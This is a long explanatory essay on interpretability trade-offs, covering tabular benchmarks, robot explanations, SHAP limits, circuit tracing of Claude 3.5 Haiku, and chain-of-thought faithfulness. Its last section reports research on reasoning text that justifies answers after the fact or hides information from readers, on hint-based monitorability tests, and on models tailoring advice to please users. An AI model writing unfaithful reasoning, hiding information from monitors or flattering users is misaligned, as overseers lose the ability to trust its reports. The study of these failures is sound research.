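*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites earlier work by Hand showing that simple models often reached more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. Whether 90% is enough depends on the use, and complex models have improved since Hand's comparison.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark, is the broadest recent comparison. It tested 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets, chosen by hand from 1,053 because they were realistic prediction tasks. The strongest interpretable entry was the explainable boosting machine (EBM). An EBM is a generalized additive model, a type that *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes as allowing an arbitrary function for the influence of each feature. A bank's EBM might have one curve for how income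 affects the risk of default, another for age, and perhaps a few charts for pairs of features. The program makes a prediction by adding up the values it reads from these curves and charts, and a person can do the same.

TabArena ranks models by Elo, the rating system used in chess. A model rated 400 points above another is expected to win ten times for every loss. The table shows some of the results, with each model in its strongest form. The last column is calculated from the ratings.

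| Model | Kind | Elo | Expected wins against the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | neural network | 1569 | |
| CatBoost | boosted trees (many small trees, each correcting the last) | 1489 | 39% |
| EBM | additive, interpretable | 1292 | 17% |
| Random forest | average of many trees | 1201 | 11% |
| Linear model | weighted sum, interpretable | 919 | 2% |

The EBM ranks clearly below the leaders but above the random forest, which is opaque. Elo counts wins and ignores their size, so Erickson and colleagues also report how much lower the best method's error was on each dataset. The average gap is 14.4% for the EBM and 30.6% for the linear model. Even RealMLP has an average gap of 6.4%, since no method wins everywhere. On yes-or-no questions, they measure error by how often a model ranks a negative case above a positive one. If an EBM did that for 10 pairs in 100, a 14.4% gap would mean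 that the best method did it for about 8.6.

The leading models have since pulled further ahead. Foundation models for tables are neural networks trained in advance on a great many tables, so they can make predictions on a new table without the usual training. *TabPFN-3* (2026) claims that a version of one such model beats every model outside its family on TabArena by more than 200 points, which corresponds to about three wins in four. Its successor ranks first in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). Both papers are developers' reports on their own products, but the direction of the change is believable, and the top models in the later rankings are all opaque.

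Other researchers have tried to make these stronger models readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) modifies a foundation model called TabICL so that each prediction is a weighted vote among past cases, with weights that anyone can inspect. On 55 yes-or-no datasets, the readable versions were right 82.79% to 82.88% of the time, compared with 83.33% for the strongest version of TabICL. The difference was not statistically significant. It amounts to about five extra mistakes per thousand predictions, which is negligible for many uses but perhaps not for a lender with a million applicants.

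Only the last step of this model is readable. A loan officer can see that an applicant got a low score because she resembled three earlier customers who defaulted, but that resemblance was computed by a neural network. The same problem came up with the hospital robot, whose rules explain everything except why it classified a coat as a person. Strictly speaking, the modified TabICL is not an interpretable model, so its accuracy is little evidence of how much accuracy a fully interpretable model would lose.

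Averages also hide large differences between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On one dataset, logistic regression, a linear model for classification, scored 0.701 against 0.716 for the boosted-tree program XGBoost. On another, it scored 0.358 against 0.974. A single decision tree scored 0.932 on that second dataset, so doing well there required a nonlinear model but not an opaque one. The paper's own method, a neural network whose internal features are meant to be recognisable to people, scored within 0.02 of XGBoost on six datasets and 0.064 below it on the seventh. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) similarly reports that its partly readable network performs comparably to an opaque counterpart.

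Results like these come from people presenting a new method, and Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that such comparisons can unintentionally favour that method. Rudin suspects a bias the other way, because journals tend to reject papers that find no gain from a new algorithm, which encourages researchers to neglect simple baselines. Both may well be right. A benchmark like TabArena is less exposed to either problem because its organisers tune every model by the same procedure.

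Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting numbers, EBMs and symbolic regression (a search for a formula that fits the data) reliably performed well. For predicting categories, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's measurable properties were little help in choosing one, so a developer who wants an accurate interpretable classifier has to try several. Methods that search for especially compact models took much longer to train, which the study calls an "interpretability tax". That comparison is with simple baselines, though, and in TabArena, tuning an EBM took about a fifth as long as tuning RealMLP.

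*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews smaller studies. In one, on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, opaque combinations of models were more accurate than decision trees and rule lists, but the difference was limited. In another, on policy decisions, the interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain. Giving up accuracy to use an interpretable type of model therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand it. A decision tree with 200 branches, for example, is readable in principle but hard to follow in practice.

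Rudin's defenders can reasonably object that TabArena doesn't test her claim, which is about data that an analyst has prepared over several rounds, with features chosen for their meaning. TabArena uses each dataset as it stands, and Erickson and colleagues say that better features could change the ranking. For example, if an analyst adds a column for the ratio of debt to income, a linear model can use a pattern that a neural network might have found without it. The main question the benchmarks leave open is how much of the gap this kind of work would close. I would guess a good deal on some datasets and very little on others, but the work takes an expert's time, so any accuracy it recovered would come with higher labour costs.

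The comparisons fit the claim that accuracy and interpretability don't necessarily conflict on a given tabular dataset, but they fit less well with the idea that a designer can insist on interpretable models everywhere without losing accuracy. A good additive model is usually modestly less accurate than the best opaque ones. The gap varies, and the only dependable way to measure it is to build both. Rudin makes a similar suggestion, that organisations selling opaque models should have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

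### Pixels, sentences and long tasks

Most of what an autonomous system does isn't prediction from a table. A camera image is a grid of brightness values, and a single pixel isn't meaningful the way an applicant's income is. Rudin says that the choice of algorithm matters for images and speech, and that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision. Semenova and colleagues warn that the decision trees they used to estimate Rashomon ratios may not suit images.

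For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with prototypes, which are parts of training pictures that the network has learned to treat as typical. Given a photograph of a sparrow, the network matches the head to that of one clay-coloured sparrow and the throat to that of another, then adds up the similarities to reach a label. Because the network uses the prototypes to calculate the label, pointing to them explains the result more faithfully than an explanation constructed afterwards. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from, but harder to train.

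This would help with the hospital robot, because an engineer could see that the coat matched a prototype of a person's shoulders and add more pictures of coats to the training data. But a neural network still computes the similarity, and nobody can follow that part from input to output. Matching the performance of the network the model came from is also an easier test than matching the best image software available. The example makes it plausible that designers can make vision systems more readable with little loss of performance, but it doesn't give them a fully interpretable model that performs as well.

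The gap is wider for language and for tasks that take many steps. No interpretable model can hold a general conversation, write a large program or book a complicated trip as well as the leading language models. A designer who insisted on one would have to give up the product, so "how many percentage points?" is no longer the right question. (Language models do write out reasoning in words, and keeping that text readable may cost some performance too, but readable text is a different thing from a readable model.)

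If a default requirement meant using an interpretable model, a program that scores loan applications would therefore lose little performance, but a robot that has to recognise people would lose too much to be practical. Many systems contain both kinds of component. A hospital could reasonably ask for an interpretable model in the part of its robot that estimates from a table how busy each corridor will be, and accept an opaque one in the part that processes camera images.

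### The stuck door

Planning involves a different trade-off, because a planner's best action may look like a mistake to someone who knows less. Suppose the robot comes to a fork where a nurse is standing. The main corridor normally takes 60 seconds and the back corridor takes 80. The robot has received a message that an automatic door at the far end of the main corridor is stuck, which would add a 40-second wait for someone to open it. The back corridor is now faster, at 80 seconds against 100, but the nurse doesn't know about the door and expects the robot to take the main corridor.

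The robot can take the back corridor and explain why, or take the main corridor, which needs no explanation. Planning researchers call the first approach model reconciliation. The robot has a model of the building and an estimate of the nurse's model. It looks for the fewest corrections it could give her that would lead her to judge its route the best too. If the robot also knows that the lift is out of order and the pharmacy has closed, it still mentions only the door, because neither of those facts affects the choice between the corridors.

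This is close to a contrastive answer from a BDI agent, except that the robot chooses what to say based on what the listener doesn't know. If the nurse already knew about the door, the robot wouldn't need to say anything. The explanation is faithful as long as the robot draws it from the model it plans with. A false statement, such as that the main corridor is closed for cleaning, would make the route seem just as sensible, so a designer has to rule out false statements separately.

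A simple way to compare the two options is to add the time for the route to the cost of the explanation, and to allow only those combinations that leave the nurse agreeing with the route:

$$\text{total} = \text{route time} + w \times \text{number of facts explained}$$

The weight w states how many seconds of delay it is worth accepting to avoid explaining one fact.

| Option | Route time | Facts explained | Total | Does the nurse agree? |
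|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back corridor, no explanation | 80 | 0 | 80 | no |
| Back corridor, mention the door | 80 | 1 | 80 + w | yes |
| Main corridor, no explanation | 100 | 0 | 100 | yes |

The robot should explain if w is below 20 and take the expected route if it is above 20. If the message occupies the nurse for four seconds, and the hospital counts each second of her time as three of the robot's, then w is 12. Explaining gives a total of 92, which is lower than the expected route's 100. If six people at the fork each had to stop and listen, explaining would add 72 and bring the total to 152, so the robot should take the expected route.

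Explaining is usually better when the situation repeats. If the door stays stuck all day and the robot passes the same nurse fifty times, telling her once still takes 12 seconds, whereas taking the slower route she expects every time adds 1,000 seconds. The expected route makes more sense for one-off encounters with people who are busy or can't hear.

The calculation depends on the robot's estimate of what the nurse believes, which will often be wrong. The robot then gives explanations she doesn't need or leaves out the one she does. Searching for the smallest explanation also takes computing time. Ten differences between the two models give 1,024 possible sets of facts to mention. For each set, the planner may have to check which route would seem best to the nurse, so a real planner would need shortcuts.

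The quiet option also has drawbacks. The nurse sees the robot do what she expected, so she doesn't learn that the door is stuck, which she might have wanted to know before pushing a trolley that way. The parcel arrives 20 seconds late and nobody can tell why. If a rule required explanations only for surprising actions, some designers would comply by making their systems act conventionally. The lost performance would be hard to see, because no one records the better action the system didn't take.

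### Turning early

A robot can also make its goal clear by how it moves. Roboticists call a motion legible if an observer can tell early on what the goal is. Legible motion can add very little distance. For example, two doors might stand two metres apart at the end of a ten-metre hall, with the robot starting midway between them. A straight line to the right-hand door is 10.05 metres long, but two metres down the hall the robot is only 20 centimetres off centre, so an observer can't be sure which door it is heading for. If the robot instead moves across within those first two metres and then drives straight ahead, it is already a full metre off centre at that point, and its path is 10.24 metres long, less than 2% longer than the straight line.

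Slowing down delays the robot more than turning early does. A robot that normally travels at one metre per second loses three seconds if it halves its speed over the last three metres to avoid startling anyone, compared with about a fifth of a second if it turns early. In a narrow corridor, there may be no room to turn early. These figures come from geometry alone, and a real robot also has to accelerate, steer and avoid people.

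Walker (2025), in *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent*, treats the balance between performance and understandability as something a designer should be able to adjust. One of his methods learns how people interpret a robot's movements and gives the designer a single setting that balances the impression the motion makes against task performance. Another, for software that helps a person steer a robot remotely, balances how much the software assists against how easily the operator can understand it. He applies these methods on top of existing programmed behaviour, which should reduce the work of adding them to a new robot.

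He also warns that a bad attempt at transparency can be worse than none, since a robot that distracts its co-workers with badly timed alerts is a hazard. Legible motion largely avoids that problem because nobody has to stop and listen, but it conveys much less than an explanation. A nurse who sees the robot turn early knows it is heading for the right-hand door, but if she thinks the parcel belongs in the other room, she will still have to ask the robot why it is going there.

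## Can an opaque model's decisions be explained faithfully afterwards?

The hospital robot will probably keep its opaque image network, so an engineer will need a post-hoc explanation to find out why the robot mistook the coat for a person. Rudin thinks nobody should rely on such explanations for important decisions.

### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin argues that if an explanation matched the original model on every input, people could use the explanation and discard the model. If the explanation is simpler than the model, it must differ from the model on some inputs, and it is wrong about those. She is thinking mainly of surrogate models, simple models that imitate an opaque one. For example, a lender might use a neural network to approve or refuse loans, train a short decision tree to copy the network's decisions, and show each applicant the branch of the tree that fits their case.

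Suppose the tree agrees with the network on 95% of 10,000 applications. In the other 500 cases, the tree's reasons support a decision the network didn't make. These cases may be concentrated among refused applicants, who are the most likely to ask for an explanation. If the network refuses 1,000 applicants and the tree would have approved 400 of them, the tree can't explain 40% of the refusals, even though overall agreement is 95%. The lender can find these cases by running both models, but it still has no explanation to give those 400 people.

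The tree's explanations may also be unfaithful in the 9,500 cases where the models agree, because two models can reach the same decision for different reasons. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in her data. A surrogate that uses race might copy the predictions fairly well but attribute a defendant's predicted rearrest to his being black, although the original model doesn't use race. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS when it fitted a linear model to the tool's scores and concluded that the tool depended on race. She would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. The tree's explanations are therefore faithful in at most 95% of cases.

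An explanation can also be accurate but leave out too much. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a network's label. Rudin shows two almost identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The engineer could learn from such a map that the robot's network was responding to the coat, but not why it classified the coat as a person.

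### One question at a time

Defenders of post-hoc explanation can reply that the dilemma only affects explanations that try to stand in for the whole model. An applicant usually asks a narrower question. The statement "With £2,000 less debt, and everything else the same, the model would have approved you" can be exactly true even if the model has millions of parameters.

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, points out that an employee can explain being late by saying that the bus didn't come, without describing what happened in anyone's brain, and that physicists can model how a fluid flows while ignoring its particles. But he warns that people can take in only so much information, so explanations of larger models have to leave out more. Dietterich (2016), in *Issues Concerning AI Transparency*, raises the possibility that some learned behaviour has no short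 description, because a network may have learned many local patterns and no general rule.

People can test whether a narrow explanation is faithful. Dietterich suggests changing part of the system, such as a feature or a parameter, and observing the consequences, and also checking whether users can predict what the system will do next. The lender can test the sentence about debt by reducing the debt by £2,000 and running the model again. If the engineer is right that the coat fooled the robot because it has the outline of a person's shoulders, a cardboard cut-out of the same shape should fool the robot too, and the same coat folded on a chair shouldn't. An explanation that yields no such predictions can't fail a test, so there is little reason to believe it.

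An explanation can pass such a test and still be incomplete. The sentence about debt correctly names a factor that mattered, but it doesn't describe how the network turned debt into a refusal, which an engineer would need to know to repair the network.

### What a Shapley value costs

SHAP, a widely used post-hoc method, divides the credit for a prediction among the model's input features. The shares are Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a prize among players who won it together. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) defines the share of feature i as a weighted average:

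$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

F is the set of all features, and S is any subset of F that excludes feature i. f(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S are given. The term in square brackets is the change in this average when feature i is also given. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random ordering of all the features.

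Suppose a credit model uses only income and debt. Its average predicted risk of default is 0.30. For one applicant, the prediction is 0.40 based on her income alone, 0.50 based on her debt alone, and 0.80 based on both. Income adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes after debt, so its share is the average, 0.20. Debt adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes after income, so its share is 0.30. Together the shares account for the whole difference between 0.30 and 0.80.

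With n features there are 2ⁿ possible groups of features, counting the empty one. That is 1,048,576 groups for 20 features and over a billion for 30. For each group S, the program estimates f(S), the model's average score when only the features in S are known, by filling in the rest from other customers' records. With 100 such records, 20 features require about 105 million runs of the model. At a thousandth of a second per run, explaining one applicant's score would take about 29 hours.

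Sampling requires much less computation. The program picks a random order for the features, takes one past customer's record, and replaces that customer's values with the applicant's one at a time, noting how the output changes. With 20 features, this takes 21 runs of the model. Repeating it 1,000 times takes 21,000 runs, or 21 seconds.

The result is an estimate. If a feature's contribution typically varies by 0.10 from one repetition to the next, 1,000 repetitions leave a standard error of about 0.003. Making the estimate ten times more precise would take a hundred times as many repetitions. An error that size doesn't matter when the features' shares are 0.30 and 0.05. If they are 0.021 and 0.019, the lender could easily tell the applicant the wrong main reason, and might give her a different one if she asked again.

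LIME, another popular method, makes altered copies of a case, runs the model on them, and fits a simple model to the results. According to *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023), LIME's explanations can be unstable because the copies are chosen at random, and LIME takes more computation than the versions of SHAP that use the structure of tree models.

Running the model this many times becomes a serious problem when the model is large. *Rule of Thumb* (2026), which includes a test on a language model that predicts the outcomes of court cases, calls SHAP and LIME impractical for language models unless only a handful of cases need explaining. Gradient methods, which calculate how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, are quicker, but they need access to the model's weights, which most companies that sell language models don't give their customers. The method in *Rule of Thumb* does most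 of its computation for the first explanation, and later ones are almost instantaneous. It produced 101 explanations in about the time SHAP took for its seven fastest. The method's developers made this comparison, and it measured speed, not faithfulness. *Selective Explanations* (2024) also calls the number of runs prohibitive for large models, and offers guidance for providers who can run the model only a limited number of times per explanation.

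### Which models are hard to explain exactly

An algorithm can sometimes find exact Shapley values without going through every group of features. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that, if the features are statistically independent, finding the values is as hard as finding the model's average output. This is feasible for linear regression and decision trees, even with many features. For logistic regression and some neural networks, it is "#P-hard", meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula, a problem with no known fast general method.

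*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) finds that the type of prediction can also affect how hard SHAP values are to compute. At least some versions of SHAP can be computed quickly and exactly for combinations of decision trees that predict a number. For combinations that choose a category, and for a range of neural networks, exact computation is intractable even when the features are independent.

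These results don't show that neural networks are impossible to explain. Shapley values are also hard to compute for logistic regression, because they average over a huge number of imaginary cases, yet anyone can read that model's weights and see how much each feature counts.

Some other questions do get harder to answer as models become more opaque. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) considers how many features could change at once without changing the decision. A program can answer this quickly for a perceptron, which compares a weighted sum with a threshold, and for a type of decision diagram. For a network with several layers, the problem is NP-hard, so every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. *Hard to Explain* (2024) adds that explanations should refer only to realistic cases, not, say, to a 19-year-old with 30 years' work experience. If a neural network classifies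 cases as realistic or unrealistic, finding an exact explanation for even a simple model can become as hard as finding one for the network.

These are all worst-case results, so we can't tell from them how long a typical explanation takes. They make it very unlikely that anyone will find a fast, exact method that works for every opaque model, but they don't rule out approximations or methods that work on most of the models people build.

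### Exact answers to the wrong question

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) presents a different problem, which would remain even if exact Shapley values could be computed instantly. Its theorem covers methods that are "complete" and "linear". Completeness means that the features' shares add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. Linearity means that, if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the share it would have got on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have these properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a reference input, such as a black picture, to the real one.

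People often use these shares to predict what the model would do if a feature changed slightly. The theorem says that somebody who knows only the shares can't be sure of doing better than random guessing:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Suppose someone uses the shares to judge whether a model responds to a feature. Sensitivity is the chance of answering "yes" when it does, and specificity is the chance of answering "no" when it doesn't, each measured on the model where that chance is lowest. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "yes" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No method of reading the shares guarantees a better combination than these two ways of guessing.

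The theorem requires that the feature can vary around its present value, that some of the averaged cases lie outside the range the user is asking about, and that the model is flexible enough to behave differently inside and outside that range. Neural networks for realistic tasks usually meet these conditions, but linear models don't.

Suppose a model predicts risk from debt alone. An applicant owes £10,000, her predicted risk is 0.30, and the average is 0.20. By completeness, debt gets the whole difference, a share of +0.10, whatever the model predicts at £9,000 or £11,000. Around £10,000, predicted risk might rise with debt in one model and fall in another. The applicant could read the share as advice to pay off some of the debt, which would lower her predicted risk in the first model but raise it in the second.

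To check whether this problem arises in real networks, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether the shares could show which direction to move a feature in, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method they tried was about as good as guessing.

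They recommend testing the model directly by running it many times with the feature changed. To establish the correct answers in their experiments, they made 20 altered copies of a case for each feature. For 20 features this takes 400 runs, compared with 21,000 in the sampling example above. The theorem counts against reading Shapley values as advice, but it supports answering one well-defined question at a time. Direct testing takes many more runs when features interact, since trying every combination of 20 values for three features takes 8,000 runs.

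### Tracing one word

The methods so far mostly identify which inputs mattered. Researchers have to look inside a network to find out what it did with those inputs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this for language models. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, developed the method.

A language model reads a prompt as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next token. Its attention layers move information between tokens, and its MLP layers process the information at each token. A single neuron in an MLP layer usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so looking at neurons one by one doesn't help much. The method works around this in six steps:

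1. The researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the MLP layers. It is built from units that they call features. (These are internal to the network, unlike the input features above.) Training penalises having many features active at once, so a feature often ends up representing something recognisable, such as Texas.
2. For a particular prompt, they substitute the transcoder for the MLP layers, keep the original attention patterns, and add "error nodes" to make up for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. The output is now identical to the original model's.
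3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activity by the strength of the connection. This produces a graph that leads from the words of the prompt to one output token.
4. They remove the less important features. This typically leaves a tenth of them and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explained.
5. People look at text that activates each remaining feature, give the feature a label, and group similar ones together.
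6. The researchers change some of these features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. It also showed a shortcut that bypassed Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the Texas step was real, because the researchers couldn't have changed the answer to one they chose if their explanation had been merely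 plausible.

### How often tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the researchers found only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Ameisen and colleagues give more detailed measurements for an 18-layer research model. Without error nodes, their best transcoder produced the same next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easier prompts, where the original model was very confident. In the full graphs, about 61% of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt, and the rest came from error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

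Sometimes the graph fails to explain the step a person would ask about. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it chose B because features marked B as the correct answer. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step happened in the attention layers. When somebody asked for malware in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal because nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes. This is a worrying limitation for investigations, which often involve unusual inputs.

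The intervention tests are encouraging but not conclusive. The graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influenced another had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. When Lindsey and colleagues changed features in both the transcoder version and the original model, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged quickly over further layers. They also usually reported the intervention at whichever layer had the largest effect. Because the test's setup guarantees some of the agreement, they rely most on changes in the model's output, such as its answering "Sacramento".

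A successful intervention doesn't show that the researchers have found the only correct description. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), different methods of analysis can give several distinct circuits for the same behaviour, another case of the Rashomon effect. Researchers can also mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues could check every possible sum in two-digit addition, but they at first thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

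### Hours per prompt

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder on one H100, a high-end AI processor, takes about 210 hours for a model with 2 billion parameters and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, that costs about $630 and $11,500. Developers pay this once per model, and presumably again after a major update. Anthropic (2025) has released free software for making the graphs on popular open models, which saves other researchers some of the work.

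The labour is harder to spread across many decisions. Anthropic estimates that a person needs a few hours to understand one graph, even for a prompt of only tens of words. That work explains the choice of one token for one prompt. If each graph takes three hours, explaining 1,000 decisions a day would take 375 people working eight-hour days. By contrast, Huynh and colleagues spent two hours writing a sentence template that could serve every later decision of the same kind.

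Newer work extends the method to other kinds of model and is meant to reduce the labour. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that handles both pictures and text, which is closer to what the hospital robot needs. Human experts still have to work out the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLP blocks in an image generator and compared the resulting pictures with the originals on 512 prompts. They were similar but not identical.

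*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses software to group the features, and *ADAG* (2026) uses it both to group them and to describe them in words. Ameisen and colleagues had found that no automatic grouping they tried covered all the cases they needed, and that human labels were generally more reliable than automatic ones. Automatic descriptions would therefore need especially careful testing, but software can also run many of the intervention tests.

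### Can everyone afford it?

Sarkar argues that explanations use storage, computing and energy even after somebody has built the tool. Cloud providers charge by the amount of computing, so even worthwhile explanations could become something only richer users can afford. He gives no measurements, and he accepts that the costs of not explaining may be greater.

The argument is weak for small models. At 21 seconds each, explaining a million credit scores would take about 5,800 hours on one processor core, or $290 at five cents an hour.

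The cost argument is much stronger for large models. Suppose a language model costs one cent per run, and a rough Shapley explanation takes 1,000 runs. A million decisions would then cost $10,000, and explaining them all would cost $10 million, with energy use rising by a similar factor. But the lender could explain decisions only on request. If one applicant in a hundred asked, and 20 runs were enough to answer a specific question, the explanations would cost $2,000. The lender would also have to store every application and keep the old version of the model, which is probably affordable. Sarkar cites studies in which people rarely wanted explanations from everyday systems such as search suggestions.

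Tracing is expensive at present mostly because of labour, not energy. An H100 uses up to about 700 watts, so 3,844 hours of training takes roughly 2,700 kilowatt-hours, about as much electricity as a typical British household uses in a year. Each graph then takes some computing, but three hours of an expert's time at $50 an hour adds $150 per prompt. Sarkar's conclusion that people can't always afford an explanation is therefore right for tracing. If software takes over the labelling, computing and energy could become the larger part of the cost, since people would probably ask for far more graphs.

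## Is a language-model agent's written reasoning a faithful explanation at no extra cost?

An expert may need hours to trace how a language model chose a single word. But many agents that run on these models already write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. If that text faithfully explains each decision, the explanation takes no extra work, and a default requirement for faithful explanations would be easy to meet.

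### Why the text looks free

Suppose a language-model agent is booking a flight to Lisbon for someone with a meeting there at 15:00. Before booking, it might write: "The 09:10 lands at 11:50 and costs £140. The 12:30 costs £80 but lands at 15:10, which is too late. Book the 09:10." A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token can depend on all the earlier ones, so the agent can use these sentences to work out which flight to book.

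OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company trains its models to write such notes through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good results on tasks. The models learn to try different strategies and recognise mistakes before they answer. A developer therefore pays to generate the text to get better answers. By contrast, Huynh and colleagues' sentence templates and the thousands of model runs behind a Shapley value serve only to explain.

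This kind of training usually rewards the answer and ignores the text before it, so nothing forces the text to describe the computation that produced the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists three ways the text can fail to do so. The model may have settled on an answer before writing the text, which then merely justifies it. The model may need the extra computation that comes with producing more tokens, although the words don't describe that computation. Or the wording may carry information that an ordinary reader doesn't notice.

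The first failure is possible whenever a model can do the task without writing anything. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found the intermediate step, Texas, inside the network before the model had written any of its answer, "Austin". If the model had also written "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin", that sentence would have been a roughly accurate account of how it reached the answer, but the answer wouldn't have depended on it.

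Written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. A typical language model passes information through a fixed number of layers for each token, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence when each step depends on the last. To complete a longer series, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. An agent comparing forty itineraries with several connections each would probably have to write down partial results, which a person could then read. Researchers can test whether a model relies on its written steps by altering or deleting some and seeing whether its answers get worse.

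Models are quickly becoming able to do more without writing out their reasoning. The forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tests Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on questions it must answer immediately. It estimates that Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about three minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5. This estimate is shaky because the tests included too few long tasks. To compensate, the post adds ten imaginary sets of long tasks and assumes that Astra would fail them all. Without that assumption, the estimate is two and a half hours.

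The scores on individual tests are more reliable. Without written reasoning, Astra scored 100% on a test that requires several successive look-ups, up from 63% for GPT-5.5, and 92% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, up from 28%. On tasks like these, Astra could write its reasoning after reaching an answer, and the answers would be just as good. Davies and Bearman mention press reports that Astra uses a "looped" design, which lets a model do more reasoning internally, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the reports.

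### Does the reasoning mention the hint?

Researchers can't observe directly whether a chain of thought is faithful, so one common test adds a known influence to the prompt and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 150 five-option medical exam questions. They asked each question with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a sentence claiming that doctors most often diagnose the case as D. A second language model, the monitor, then read only the reasoning and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer.

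The result is a measure of monitorability, which is how well a reader of the chain of thought can detect a given property of the model's behaviour. Calculating it is complicated by the fact that the model would sometimes have chosen D anyway. The formula, which Lewis-Lim and colleagues take from work by Guan and colleagues in 2025, first estimates the smallest share of D answers that the hint must have caused:

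$$R = \frac{P(D \mid \text{hint}) - P(D \mid \text{no hint})}{P(D \mid \text{hint})}$$

The monitor should flag at least this share of the D answers, and it should raise few false alarms:

$$\text{monitorability} = \min\left(1, \frac{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{hint}, D)}{R}\right) \times \sqrt{N_0 \times N_1}$$

N₀ is the share of no-hint runs that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged. N₁ is the same share for runs that had the hint but ended in some other answer.

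Suppose a model chooses D in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and in 50 of 100 runs with it. The hint then accounts for at least 30 of the 50 D answers, so R is 0.6. If the monitor flags 24 of those 50, or 48%, the first factor is 0.48 / 0.6 = 0.8. If it also wrongly flags 10 of the 100 runs without the hint and 5 of the 50 runs with the hint that ended in another answer, N₀ and N₁ are both 0.9. The score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flagged every run or no runs would score 0.

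On the medical questions, the small open model Qwen3-4B scored 0.87. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the monitor judged that the reasoning had ignored the hint in only 6% of the responses that gave the hinted answer. This is encouraging because, according to Lewis-Lim and colleagues' summary, studies from 2023 and 2025 showed that reasoning often leaves out inputs that changed the answer. Those studies used different models and hints, however, so the comparison doesn't establish that models' reasoning has generally become more faithful.

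A second test used the user's own opinion as the hint and checked whether the model adjusted its advice to please the user. The monitor did better when a short profile stated the opinion than when the model had to infer it from e-mails or browsing history. An agent that reads somebody's inbox usually has to infer the opinion, which is the harder case for the monitor.

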